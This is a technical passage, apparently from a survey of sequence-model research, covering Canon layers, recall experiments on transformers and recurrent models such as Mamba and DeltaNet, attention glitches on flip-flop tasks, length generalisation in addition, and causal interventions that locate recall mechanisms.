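Based has a type of layer that uses the first terms of the series for the exponential function, which softmax uses, to approximate ordinary attention without comparing every pair of tokens. Based also uses exact attention over a short window of recent tokens. Researchers have since used interventions to test whether trained Based and Mamba models divide the work this way.

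H3 and Based are now mainly of historical interest, but later work kept the short convolution and the multi-query task. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) traces the convolution from H3 to Mamba and to gated linear attention (GLA), a linear attention layer whose memory decays. Gated DeltaNet also has a short convolution.

### Canon layers

In most of these models, the short convolution sits inside the sequence mixer. Allen-Zhu separated it from the mixer and tested what it contributes by itself. The resulting Canon layer adds a weighted mix of the current token and the three before it to each token's representation:

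h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

The symbol ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication. If the previous token's representation is (4, 10) and w₁ is (0.5, −0.2), that token contributes (2, −2). At the 3 in the recall example, the layer adds the weighted representations of C, 2 and A.

If each coordinate has its own weights, each distance gets a recognisable pattern, so later layers can distinguish the previous token from the one before it. Even fixed random weights helped noticeably. But using the same weight for every coordinate at a given distance, such as 0.4 for the previous token and 0.2 for the one before it, could make the model worse.

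Canon layers can go in four places in each transformer block: before attention, inside attention (on the queries, keys and values), before the feed-forward network, and inside that network. Each position helped by itself, and using all four generally helped most. Smeared keys, by comparison, blend only the keys and reach back only one token.

The four together add few parameters. The follow-up paper, *Physics of Language Models* (2026), reports an increase of 0.151% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Allen-Zhu's 2025 figure for that size, 0.0063%, is about 24 times smaller, probably because it counts only one block. The increase in running time is larger. In a simple implementation, text generation took 20.8% longer.

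Associative recall was too shallow a test for Allen-Zhu's purpose, because small models with few layers can solve it. Allen-Zhu used five harder tasks instead, which the model had to answer without writing out intermediate steps. The gains in the table are for transformers with Canon layers in all four places.

| Task | What the model must do | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | Follow a chain of pairs for k steps: given A→C and C→F, answer F for A when k = 2 | 2 to 4 times as many steps |
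| Brevo | List everything on which an item depends, directly or indirectly | Dependency graphs about 30% larger |
| Capo | Store facts from invented biographies, each seen 100 times | 10–15% more knowledge |
| Mano | Evaluate arithmetic modulo 23: (4 × 7) + (9 − 2) gives 12 | Expressions 30% longer |
| Lano | Produce long sentences that obey a nested grammar | Grammars about twice as hard |

On Depo, a standard transformer scored near zero at four steps, while the version with Canon layers got more than half of the eight-step questions right. In a harder variant, each name was 5 to 7 tokens long, so a pair was far longer than the four-token window. The standard model failed completely, while the version with Canon layers reached high accuracy at 16 steps.

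The percentages for the other tasks are rougher. The 30% for Brevo means that a model with Canon layers handles graphs of 90 items about as well as a standard one handles 70. But this overstates the gain for the largest model, which scored 81% on 90 items with Canon layers and 92% on 70 items without them. Canon layers also helped mainly on larger graphs, raising that model's accuracy from 53% to 65% at 110 items but leaving it at 92% at 70.

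Access to neighbouring tokens can't explain the gain on Depo, because it saves at most one attention layer, while the number of steps the models could handle doubled or quadrupled. Adding Canon layers to the first block alone produced only a small part of the gain. In some runs, Canon layers barely changed the learning curves for one-step questions and made a difference only on questions with two or more steps.

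In Allen-Zhu's explanation, the model first learns to follow one step, then two, then three. To learn a further step, the early layers must start to preserve information that the shorter chains didn't need, often at earlier tokens. Attention can pass the error signal back to those tokens only after it has learned which tokens to attend to, while Canon layers give the signal a short, direct path from the start. The learning curves fit this account, but no experiment blocked that path while leaving the rest of the Canon layer intact. Allen-Zhu also says that a standard transformer could reach similar accuracy with unlimited training, so the measured gain is in learning speed.

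These results don't show whether models with Canon layers are easier to understand, because Allen-Zhu left analyses of the models' internals out of the paper. Local mixing could make them harder to understand, because when every block spreads information about C over the next three positions, restoring a single position in an interchange intervention may no longer isolate where the model stored that information.

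The main result for recurrent models was that earlier comparisons had been unfair, because much of Mamba2's apparent advantage came from its built-in convolution. With Canon layers, GLA could follow four steps instead of one, and it matched or outperformed Mamba2. Without its convolution, Mamba2 fell to the level of plain GLA. Gated DeltaNet depended less on its convolution but still needed it for Mano and Lano. Allen-Zhu reports that preliminary runs with up to 8 billion parameters follow the same trends. Boesch and Wee found the same kind of problem in their recall experiment, in which a short convolution almost erased the benefit of a delta-rule update.

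### Is the limit in the architecture or in the training?

All the experiments so far compare trained models, so a training failure can look like a limit of the architecture. Okpekpe and Orvieto raised this objection against *Zoology*, which had concluded that recurrent models need a width about equal to the input length to solve multi-query recall. They repeated its experiments with the original learning rates and then with a finer grid. The original grid had skipped the narrow range in which Mamba learns. With a suitable learning rate, Mamba solved long inputs at widths far smaller than their length, and even a single layer reached 99%.

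Hyena still trailed attention at small widths after tuning. Okpekpe and Orvieto cite a proof by Jelassi and colleagues that a model's state must grow in proportion to the length of the random strings it copies, so a memory of fixed size must fail at some length. Okpekpe and Orvieto's thesis that transformers and SSMs differ mainly in how well they train is therefore too broad, but they do show that some widely reported failures occurred well before the memory was full.

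They suspect that decay makes Mamba hard to train because the training signal reaching a stored token fades along with the stored value. DeltaNet's update leaves every direction except the current key's unchanged, so it avoids this fading. Among the recurrent models they tested, only DeltaNet was as insensitive to the learning rate as attention. This result fits their explanation, but DeltaNet and Mamba differ in other ways too.

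Okpekpe and Orvieto also removed the convolution from Mamba and still got 98%. This is compatible with Allen-Zhu's result because the tasks differ. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested a single lookup, which one layer can learn without a convolution if the learning rate is chosen carefully. Allen-Zhu gave Mamba2 a fixed training budget on tasks that mostly require several steps, where the model may succeed only if a convolution speeds up learning.

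### Starting training closer to attention

If the problem lies in training, better starting weights should help even when the architecture stays the same. Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024), in *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, tested this with Mamba. They began by writing the influence of position j on the output at position i as a single product:

Mᵢⱼ = Cᵢᵀ(Aᵢ ⋯ Aⱼ₊₁)Bⱼ

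Here Bⱼ controls how the layer writes token j into the state, each A is the fraction of the state kept at one step, and Cᵢ controls how the layer reads the state. In models that had failed to learn copying, the layers mostly used recent tokens. If each A is 0.9, a token 50 positions back keeps only about 0.5% of its influence. If each A is close to 1, almost nothing fades and Mᵢⱼ becomes Cᵢ·Bⱼ, which is a query times a key, so the layer works like linear attention.

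The repair sets the starting weights so that A is close to 1. It also makes the weights for B and C similar, so that tokens with similar representations attend to each other. For Mamba2, it makes the short convolution pass each token through unchanged at first. Training can later change all of these weights.

Trockman and colleagues tested every combination of these changes, plus a change to the step size, on ten seeds. In the original Mamba, only the change to A made a significant difference. In Mamba2, the changes worked better together and often brought accuracy to 100%. With the new starting weights, a four-layer Mamba learned to copy strings twice as long as those in training, with reasonable accuracy, within a few hundred training steps. Earlier work had reported tens of thousands. A Mamba2 with the new starting weights and a state size of 32 copied about as well as one with the usual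 starting weights and a state size of 512. On multi-query recall, Mamba2 could fit inputs of 1,800 tokens or more, compared with about 900 before.

These gains are strong evidence that the standard models had memory they had not learned to use. Further support comes from a Mamba pretrained on ordinary text, which also learned to copy and recall well with more training. Some of its layers had developed, on their own, almost no fading and similar weights for B and C.

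The repair gave some insight into the mechanism. When Trockman and colleagues plotted the values of Mᵢⱼ, the plot for the copying model showed a clear diagonal, with each output position drawing on the matching position in the source string. This pattern closely resembled the one in a hybrid model with one attention layer. The resemblance was weaker for recall, and the sorting plot was hard to interpret even though the model did very well. The plots average over all channels, and they don't establish that the model's answers depend on the patterns they show.

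Allen-Zhu also tested the repair on the five tasks described above, using the same starting weights, and found no measurable benefit and often some harm. Starting weights designed for copying over long distances may hinder a model that has to do something else.

### Removing a positional aid

Attention models can also depend on help during training. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, asked whether such help can be temporary. They used small transformers, mostly with two layers and about 35,000 parameters, and added a positional aid to the attention scores:

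scoreᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ/√d + g·b(i − j)

The model learns a number b for each distance between tokens. For example, a high b for a distance of 1 draws attention to the previous token, which induction needs in its first step. The gate g controls the strength of the aid and can take any value from 0 to 1.

The model scored 0.772 on associative recall when it could set the gate g freely, but only 0.095 once the experimenters set g to 0. When they kept g at 0 from the start of training, the model learned almost nothing. The main schedule held g at 0.5 for 600 steps, lowered it evenly to 0 over the next 450, and then trained the model for another 2,550 steps with g at 0.

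| How the aid was used in training | Recall accuracy without the aid |
|---|---|
| Gradual fade from step 600 to step 1,050 | 0.734 |
| Sudden removal at step 1,050 | 0.293 |
| Sudden removal at step 600 | 0.097 |
| Free use, then 2,550 more steps without it | 0.178 |
| Free use throughout | 0.095 |
| No aid at any time | 0.091 |

The most informative control in the table is the sudden removal at step 1,050. That model had at least as much help as the one with the gradual fade, and just as many steps without help afterwards, so its much lower accuracy must come from the abrupt change. A fade in only two jumps also did badly, scoring 0.212, while several smooth schedules scored about 0.75.

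Yang and colleagues explain this by the way the weights that locally minimise the loss change with g. When g falls by about 0.001 per step, as here, the minimum shifts only slightly and training can follow it. A sudden drop from 0.5 to 0 can leave the weights too far from any solution that works without the aid. They derived this with calculus for an idealised case but did not measure how far the minimum moved in their models.

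The researchers also examined three models trained with the gradual fade by replacing each attention head's output with its average at regular intervals during training and measuring the loss of accuracy. In all three models, the important heads emerged between steps 1,050 and 1,200, after the aid had gone, and attention to the correct answer became strong by step 1,500. The gradual fade therefore left the weights in a state from which training could finish a recall circuit, rather than preserving a finished one. Different heads were important in each model, so anyone interpreting the models would have to find the circuit again for every seed.

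The result also held for a model with 265,000 parameters and for a second retrieval task. It did not hold for fitting a straight-line relationship from examples, which the model could learn without the aid. At 120 tokens, almost four times the training length, recall accuracy was only 0.263 even with the aid.

A recurrent model shows a similar effect. *The Orthogonalized Read Is a Removable Training Scaffold for Recurrent Memory* (2026) studied the mLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM with a matrix memory, using an aid that gives all directions in the memory about equal strength before the query reads them. When the aid was gradually removed from models that had begun to solve the task, 13 of 16 seeds succeeded, with an average accuracy of 99.6% without the aid. Adding the aid only after training rescued none of the 12 models that were still at chance. The aid evidently changes what the memory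 learns, and the benefit can remain after the aid is removed.

### What a fair comparison needs

These experiments show that a comparison of architectures can easily measure something other than the architectures. Every model needs a fine search over learning rates and several seeds, both of which Tasklets lacked, and experimenters should report the share of successful runs alongside the best score. For instance, sudden removal at step 1,050 gave an average of 0.293 with a standard deviation of 0.128, so a single run could have given a very different result.

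Comparisons at equal parameter counts can also mislead. Okpekpe and Orvieto tested a transformer and a 12-layer Mamba, both of width 1,024, on copying. The transformer had 150 million parameters and scored 100%, while Mamba had 80 million and scored 0%. Doubling Mamba's depth matched the transformer's parameter count but raised the score only to 16%. Widening the 12-layer Mamba to 1,408 also matched the count and raised the score to 100%. For recurrent models, experimenters should therefore vary depth and width separately and report the state size alongside the input length.

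All models should also have the same local mixing, the same data and the same number of training steps. A model that fails after a fixed number of steps may only be learning slowly, so it should be trained for longer before anyone concludes that it can't do the task. Repairs should be tested on several tasks because they may improve one ability and worsen another, as the starting weights for Mamba did. If a model was trained with an aid, the final test should include a run without it.

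When Allen-Zhu gave all the architectures Canon layers, most of the differences between the recurrent models disappeared, but transformers still followed chains two to four times as long as the recurrent models could. The recurrent models struggled to reach 99% accuracy even on one or two steps, and errors multiply along a chain. If each step is right 95% of the time, all eight steps are right only about 66% of the time. Lack of memory does not explain the gap, since an input in the smallest version of the harder Depo task holds less than 1,700 bits of information, while the state of a 12-layer Mamba2 has about 1.2 million numbers, or roughly 98,000 per layer. The gap may partly reflect training, because Allen-Zhu tried only a handful of learning rates (four for Mano), which may be too few to find the narrow range that a recurrent model needs.

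## Experiments on attention errors: remembering one bit and adding long numbers

Attention models did better than recurrent models in the recall experiments, but they do worse when they have to remember only a single bit. An LSTM does this perfectly, while transformers that seem to have learned the task still make rare, irregular retrieval errors. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) named these errors attention glitches in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*.

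### The flip-flop experiment

In this version of the flip-flop task, the model has to remember a single bit, and each input alternates between an instruction (write, ignore or read) and a bit. The training sequences had 512 symbols, or 256 pairs. Of the instructions, 80% were ignore, 10% were write and 10% were read.

The test sequences were equally long but had a different mix of instructions. In the sparse test, 98% of the instructions were ignores, so the latest write was often far away. In the dense test, only 10% were ignores, so the model had to pick the latest of many writes.

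Such sequences are possible but very rare in training. In the training mix, the chance that none of the 100 pairs before a read contains a write is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, compared with 37% in the sparse test. Only about 70 of the roughly 4 million reads in the 160,000 training sequences would have had a gap that long.

Liu and colleagues trained their main model, a six-layer transformer with 19 million parameters, 500 times. It made no errors on new sequences with the training mix. On the sparse and dense tests, which had about 350,000 reads each, its error rate varied greatly between random seeds. The error rate on these tests also rose and fell during a single training run, even while accuracy on the training mix stayed perfect. A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters, given a twentieth as much training, made no errors on either test in any of 100 runs.

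The researchers also gave pretrained language models an English version of the task, in which Alice turned a light on or off and Bob ate fruit. The largest model had 20 billion parameters. Larger models did better, but all of them got worse as the sequences grew longer.

### Two possible causes

Using only the last few tokens can't fully explain the errors. A transformer that did this would fail on long gaps, but the trained models got most long gaps right and also made errors on dense sequences. Liu and colleagues proposed two other causes.

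One is dilution. Softmax gives every position some weight, so the weight on the right position shrinks as the input grows. Suppose the right position scores 6 points more than each of n other positions. Its weight is e⁶/(e⁶ + n), and e⁶ is about 403:

| Other positions | Weight on the right position |
|---|---|
| 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 29% |

More generally, if all scores lie between −σ and σ, none of the T positions can have a weight above 1/(1 + (T − 1)e^(−2σ)). For fixed σ, this bound falls towards zero as T grows. A weight-sparse model trained on code miscounts nested brackets in long inputs for a similar reason.

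Dilution alone may not produce a wrong answer. If ignored tokens contribute nothing to the output, the result gets smaller but still points in the right direction, and layer normalisation can restore its size. Older writes are more likely to cause errors because they carry bits of their own. Suppose that a written 1 counts as +1, a written 0 as −1, and the latest write scores 3 points more than each older one. The latest write then has as much influence as e³, or about 20, older writes. The answer is wrong if the older writes that disagree with it outnumber those that agree by more than 20. By the end of a typical training sequence there are about 25 older writes, and with random bits this happens in about one in 100,000 reads. By the end of a dense sequence there are about 114, and it happens in about one in 40 reads. This simple model would look almost perfect in training but fail irregularly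 on dense sequences, depending on the earlier bits.

Hard attention, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring position, would avoid dilution, but it can select the wrong position. Liu and colleagues analysed a model with one layer and one attention head, in which a number proportional to each token's position encodes where it is. The score that position i gives to position j then includes a term c·i·j. Suppose c is 0.0001, a write gets 10 extra points, and the only write is at position 1. From position 100, the write scores 10.01 and the current position scores 1, so the model selects the write. From position 500, the write scores 10.05 and the current position scores 25, so the model selects an ignored token. If c is negative, the first write outscores the latest over long distances. The model can work at every length only if c is exactly zero, which training is unlikely to achieve.

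The proof covers only this small model, but the researchers observed the same kind of failure in a one-layer model trained on 500-token sequences. In a test sequence of more than 800 tokens, the model attended to the correct write at early positions, but its attention later drifted to recent tokens that carried no information about the answer.

### What reduced the errors

Liu and colleagues trained 10,625 transformers in their search for a repair, with at least 25 runs for each setting. Because results varied so much between runs, the paper mostly compares orders of magnitude.

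| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Training on an equal mix of ordinary, sparse and dense sequences | By far the largest reduction; no errors found in 6 of 25 runs |
| 3 or 10 times as much ordinary data, or as many training steps | Fewer errors on sparse sequences, more on dense ones |
| Larger or smaller models | No consistent effect |
| Randomly zeroing half of the embedding entries during training (dropout) | About a hundredfold reduction on sparse sequences |
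| Fixed instead of learned position codes | Helped on dense sequences, with no clear benefit on sparse ones |
| Attention sharpening | About a tenfold reduction |
| Dropout, position codes and sharpening tuned together | Best results without more varied data, but errors remained |

Attention sharpening adds a penalty to the training loss when attention spreads over many positions. One version penalises entropy, which is 0.69 for weights of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.33 for 0.9 and 0.1, and 0 when one position has all the weight. Changing the softmax temperature, which multiplies all the scores by the same factor, can also concentrate attention, but errors remained with that change too.

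Only more varied data reliably eliminated the errors, and it was hard to find a setting that improved results on both tests. Even the six flawless runs don't prove that a model never fails, because a model that made one error per 117,000 reads on average would have about a 5% chance of making none in 350,000.

Training on more varied data works because long gaps and crowded sequences are no longer rare. Researchers can generate such cases for flip-flops. But this repair depends on knowing which cases are rare, and nobody has a complete list for ordinary text.

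### Reading the sharpened models

Sharpening could also have made the models easier to understand. If a head puts all its weight on one position, anyone can see which token it uses. Liu and colleagues looked for this effect in a simpler version of the task, in which each token is "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing" and the model outputs the stored bit at every step. One attention head can solve this task by always attending to the latest write.

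In a sharpened model with six layers and eight heads per layer, one head did exactly that. The other attention patterns were also simpler than in an ordinary model. But the model had 47 other heads, and the match didn't establish that its answers depended on this one.

Some sharpened one-layer models attended just as clearly to the wrong place, which made the mistake easy to see but left the models unreliable. They attended to an early write and ignored later ones. This happened more often when half of the training tokens were "do nothing" than when 90% were. The researchers suggest that early positions get too much emphasis because every later position can attend to them.

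Ordinary models were harder to read because the task has several valid solutions. A head can attend to the latest write, or spread its attention over all the writes that have the right bit. Attention weights can also mislead, because a token's influence depends on its value vector as well as its weight. In some correct answers, a wrong token had the largest weight, but the right token had the largest weighted value. A weight of zero rules out a token's influence on the answer only in a model with one layer and one head. In deeper models, the token's information may have reached the output through another position.

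### Forget gates and PaTH

Later designs change attention so that a new write can suppress older ones. Lin, He and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Transformer*, took the forget gate from recurrent models and built it into attention. At each token, the model computes a gate fₜ between 0 and 1. An earlier token's unnormalised attention weight is multiplied by every gate that comes after it:

weightᵢⱼ ∝ (fⱼ₊₁ ⋯ fᵢ) exp(qᵢ·kⱼ)

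This suits flip-flops well. If the gate is 0.01 at each write and 1 everywhere else, each new write multiplies the unnormalised weight of everything before it by 0.01 and leaves its own weight unchanged. The gates are also easy to inspect. In a language model, Lin and colleagues found one head whose gates quickly reduced the weight of earlier tokens and whose attention stayed local, and another that kept information across the whole context.

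A forget gate suppresses all earlier tokens equally, but PaTH can be more selective. Its score is kⱼᵀ(Hⱼ₊₁ ⋯ Hᵢ)qᵢ, where each H is one of the matrices I − βwwᵀ mentioned earlier and depends on the token at that position. Suppose all writes have the key (1, 0). If a new write sets w to (1, 0) and β to 1, the older writes' keys become (0, 0) and their scores become 0, while keys in the direction (0, 1), which hold other information, don't change.

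*PaTH Attention* (2025) compared four kinds of attention on flip-flops, using models with one layer, two heads and a width of 64. These included stick-breaking attention and attention with RoPE, the usual position code, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends only on position. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Attention | Training mix | Sparse | Dense |
|---|---|---|---|
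| RoPE | 6.9 | 40.3 | 0.01 |
| Stick-breaking | 9.6 | 38.9 | 0 |
| Forget gate | 8.3 | 36.3 | 0 |
| PaTH | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 |

PaTH clearly solves the task here, while the other three models don't. Those three hadn't learned the training mix, so their failures aren't attention glitches. With 80% ignores in training, a model that used only the last nine pairs and otherwise guessed would be wrong 0.5 × 0.8⁹ = 6.7% of the time on the training mix and 0.5 × 0.98⁹ = 41.7% of the time on the sparse test. The RoPE model's error rates are close to both. It may have used only recent pairs, an explanation that didn't fit the six-layer transformers of Liu and colleagues.

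The single layer also makes the comparison harder to interpret. In this format, an instruction and its bit are separate tokens, so a model must first match each bit to its instruction. Liu and colleagues proved that two layers can solve the task, using the first for this step. PaTH computes w with a short convolution over three tokens, which could help with the same step. As with recall, a fair test would give every model a short convolution, and it would use deeper models that make no errors on the training mix. Nobody has yet shown that PaTH or a forget gate removes the rare errors in that setting.

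Tasklets includes flip-flops and both kinds of attention, but it can't settle the question because Zuhri and colleagues tested the models on the same mix they were trained on, where the six-layer transformer was already perfect.

### Why longer inputs remain difficult

Recent theory gives a reason to expect transformers to have trouble with flip-flops as inputs get longer. The theory uses C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proved that if a task has a C-RASP program, a transformer trained in an idealised way also solves it on longer inputs. But counting alone doesn't reveal order, so if a sequence contains three writes of 1 and two of 0, the counts don't show which value was written last.

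*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) showed that a related task, retrieving what followed the last occurrence of a repeated symbol, has no program even in a version of C-RASP that can use positions. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) determined which finite-state tasks have C-RASP programs. The flip-flop is not among the building blocks of the tasks that do. In that paper's experiments, transformers handled inputs much longer than those in training on tasks with a program, but on the other tasks accuracy collapsed soon beyond the training length.

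This is consistent with the proof that two layers can solve flip-flops, because the attention scores in that construction have to grow with the length of the input to overcome dilution, so weights that work for 512 tokens may not work for 5,000. The theory doesn't fully explain the original glitches, because Liu and colleagues kept the length at 512 in their main tests and changed only the mix. *TRA* (2025), which also uses flip-flops as a test, offers another explanation for failures on longer inputs: attention has to combine a token's content and position in a single score, and the two can conflict.

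### Adding long numbers

The carry in written addition is a flip-flop, a single bit, and each column acts as an instruction. If the column's two digits add up to 10 or more, it writes a carry of 1. If they add up to 8 or less, it writes a 0. If they add up to 9, it passes on whatever carry came in, like an ignore instruction.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 9991999919909993 + 6109199190990097. Three of the 17 digits in its answer were wrong. Losing the carry in two places would produce exactly these errors, and in both places the carry had just passed through a column whose digits add up to 9. This fits the idea of an attention glitch, but the researchers had picked examples that went wrong, and GPT-4 wrote the leading digit first instead of working from the right. Another of its answers ended in 196 instead of 200, which no lost carry explains.

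Small transformers trained on addition fail almost as soon as the numbers get longer than those in training. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists addition among the tasks on which transformers typically fail at unseen lengths. A successful repair came from the diagnosis that the models lose track of which digits belong in the same column.

Ordinary position codes make this hard. With one token per digit, the units digits in 8493 + 2357 are five tokens apart, but those of two eight-digit numbers are nine tokens apart. A model that learned the right distances for short numbers therefore attends to the wrong positions when the numbers are longer.

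The repair gives digits in the same column the same code. Both units digits get code 1, both tens digits get code 2, and so on, so the model can match digits by code however far apart they are. But training on 20-digit numbers would not include code 21. The usual remedy is to start the codes at a random number for each training problem, so that one uses codes 1 to 20 and another uses 57 to 76. The model then learns to use high codes without being trained on long numbers.

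McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, trained models with such codes on numbers of up to 20 digits and reached up to 99% accuracy on 100-digit addition. Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Position Coupling*, trained models on up to 30 digits, and these worked on up to 200. The repair therefore holds for roughly five to seven times the training length, but the original problem returns when a number is long enough to need codes beyond the trained range.

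Both studies also had the models write the units digit of the answer first, which makes the carry much easier to work out. Suppose the previous column was 4 + 3 and the model wrote 8. The 8 shows that a carry of 1 came in, and since 4 + 3 + 1 is less than 10, none goes out. The model can work out each carry this way from the column before it, so it doesn't have to remember the carry over a long distance. If it writes the leading digit first, that digit may depend on every column. Writing the units digit first therefore removes most of the flip-flop problem, and the position codes repair the alignment.

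### What the repairs reveal about the cause

The flip-flop errors came from the combination of attention and the training data. Attention learned a rule that worked on common sequences but not on rare ones, while an LSTM learned the general rule from the same common sequences. Replacing the transformer with an LSTM removed the errors, and keeping the transformer but varying its training data nearly removed them. Either result alone could mislead, because it would suggest that only the part that was changed had caused the errors.

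The flip-flop errors also seem to have more than one cause. Adding ordinary training data reduced errors on sparse sequences but increased them on dense ones, while fixed position codes helped mainly on dense ones. If the errors had a single cause, each change would probably have affected both tests in the same way.

The tenfold improvement from sharpening is consistent with dilution but doesn't prove it, because the penalty also changed how the models trained. For instance, it tended to keep their weights smaller, which alone might have helped. The evidence from addition is more specific. If alignment is the problem, training with a wider range of codes should raise the maximum length by a predictable amount, which a general improvement in training would not do.

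Researchers could test the cause of a single flip-flop error by moving all the attention at the faulty read to the latest write and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. If the answer became correct, the model had stored the right bit but failed to retrieve it. If the answer stayed wrong, the fault would lie in what the model had stored at the latest write or in how later layers used it.

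## Causal interventions inside repaired models

Retraining a model without its short convolution shows whether the convolution helps with recall, but not how. Arora and colleagues used the interchange interventions described at the start to compare the internal mechanisms of seven architectures on recall. Based and Mamba both have short convolutions and do well on recall, but the experiments found the key–value link in different places in the two models, a difference that their accuracy doesn't show.

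### Restoring one position at a time

The main experiment used two-layer models. Each input had 32 key–value pairs, a divider and one query, and the vocabulary had 8,192 symbols. The researchers trained every architecture at five widths from 16 to 256, on about 100,000 examples, and kept the best of several learning rates.

In the example sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the corrupted input replaces the first C with another symbol. While running the model on this input, the researchers restored the activation from the clean input at one position between the two layers, then ran the second layer.

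Recovery at the 3 indicates induction, while recovery only at the final C means that the first layer had already found the answer, which Arora and colleagues call direct retrieval. They also tested the first C, where recovery would mean that the second layer does the whole lookup, because an activation from before the 3 can't contain information about the 3.

The table gives the average probability (%) that models of width 256 assigned to the right answer. Guessing among the 32 values in the input would give 3.1%.

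| Model | Clean input | Corrupted input | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Attention reached 100% at widths of 32 and above, and Based peaked at 98.9% at width 128. H3 and a model made only of convolutions stayed below 9% at every width, so they had no working mechanism to locate.

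In each row, restoring one position recovers nearly all of the lost probability, and restoring either of the other two recovers almost none. Attention and Based store the association at the value, while Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena have the answer at the query after one layer. The mechanism can also vary within an architecture. In the Mamba of width 32, restoring the key brought back 70.9 of the original 74.4%, so that model did its lookup in the second layer.

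If direct retrieval takes place in a single layer, a one-layer model should be able to do it. At width 256, a one-layer Mamba answered 96.25% of queries correctly, compared with 91.25% for the two-layer version. One-layer versions of attention and Based failed, as expected if they need one layer to record the association and another to use it. These results support both explanations without depending on interventions.

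### What the convolution does in Mamba

Direct retrieval describes where the answer appears, but doesn't explain how a single layer could find it. An obvious possible explanation was the short convolution, which Mamba applies to the SSM's input in every layer, with a default window of four tokens.

Arora and colleagues progressively shortened Mamba's convolution window. Accuracy was near zero with a one-token window or no convolution, but much higher with a two-token window. This would be expected if the convolution links each value to its key, because two tokens is the smallest window that includes the previous token. Based's accuracy also dropped to near zero without a short convolution, even when a long one replaced it. A short convolution isn't sufficient for good recall, though, because Hyena has one and recalls poorly.

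The researchers then intervened inside the layer, restoring only the output of the short convolution. Ten of their Mamba models, which varied in width and learning rate, had learned the task to a meaningful degree. In one of them, the convolution in the second layer moved information about the key to the value, as in ordinary induction. In the other nine, the convolution in the first layer moved that information to the next key.

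In the example, information about C therefore ends up at F. The window there covers 2, C, 3 and F, so it brings C and its value together, and the SSM only has to retrieve the result. Arora and colleagues call this unusual but count it as induction, because one step links the key to its value and another uses that link.

By that definition, Mamba does induction. The researchers missed it in the first experiment because they looked only between layers. In the second, they would have found nothing in nine of the ten models if they had restored the convolution's output only at the value, where the theory of induction places the link. Local mixing therefore made the mechanism harder to find, although restoring a single position was enough once they had found the right one.

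A two-token window can't create this link, because at F it covers only 3 and F. Models with that window still learned the task, so they must have joined key and value somewhere else, most likely at the value.

### A fuller account of a simpler Mamba

Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out that version in detail. They removed the gates, nonlinearities and decay from a one-layer Mamba and gave it a two-token convolution. At each position, the convolution supplies the current token together with the previous one. The layer stores the current token under the previous one:

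h = Σ xⱼxⱼ₋₁ᵀ

A query q then returns the sum of all the stored tokens, each weighted by how well its predecessor matches the query:

y = Σ xⱼ(xⱼ₋₁·q)

At the 3, the layer stores 3 under C, so the query C returns 3. It also stores pairs such as C under 2, but these do no harm because 2 is never a query.

Retrieval is perfect if all symbols have perpendicular vectors, but that would take as many dimensions as there are symbols. A realistic model has to use vectors that are only nearly perpendicular, and then every stored pair adds a little noise to the answer. For a single query, Koren and colleagues derived an approximate probability of success:

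p ≈ Φ(√(ND/(F + N)) − √(2 ln V))

Here D is the model's width, N the state size per channel, F the number of pairs, V the vocabulary size and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. With 16 pairs and 1,024 symbols, the formula gives 19% when N and D are both 16, 81% when both are 32, and almost 100% when both are 64. After training, the simplified models followed the predicted curve closely. A full Mamba did too, but only after the researchers adjusted a constant to fit.

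To check that trained models use this circuit, they multiplied the weight matrices together and examined the products. Individual weights are hard to interpret because one matrix can rotate its output and the next can undo the rotation, which changes the weights but not the model's behavior or the products. The products had almost exactly the predicted structure, in which the model compares the query with the previous token in each stored pair and takes its output from the current one. The memory had looked like noise, but projecting it back onto the vocabulary gave a table with entries at the pairs in the input. Removing the convolution turned nearly perfect recall into complete failure.

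This locates the mechanism and also predicts when recall will break down. However, the circuit may not be the one in a standard Mamba. It joins key and value at the value, whereas most of the models that Arora and colleagues examined joined them at the next key. The different window sizes could explain this, but nobody has shown that a full Mamba with the usual four-token window follows the simple circuit.

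### Does Mamba need the convolution?

The ablations suggest that recall depends on the convolution, but Okpekpe and Orvieto recovered much of Mamba's recall without a convolution by tuning the learning rate. Boesch and Wee measured how much tuning changes the result in tiny one-layer models with 32 pairs to remember. Under the same training settings, adding the convolution raised the accuracy of a gated delta-rule model from 0.518 to 0.983, and that of a small Mamba-2 from 0.151 to 0.592. When they tried three learning rates for the models without a convolution, the delta-rule model reached 0.870, but Mamba-2 reached only 0.172.

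Most of the apparent benefit for the delta-rule model therefore came from easier training. Mamba-2 still benefited, though Boesch and Wee say that their own implementation trains less well than the official one. The safest conclusion is that the convolution does the linking in the Mamba models that have one, and that some models can learn recall without it.

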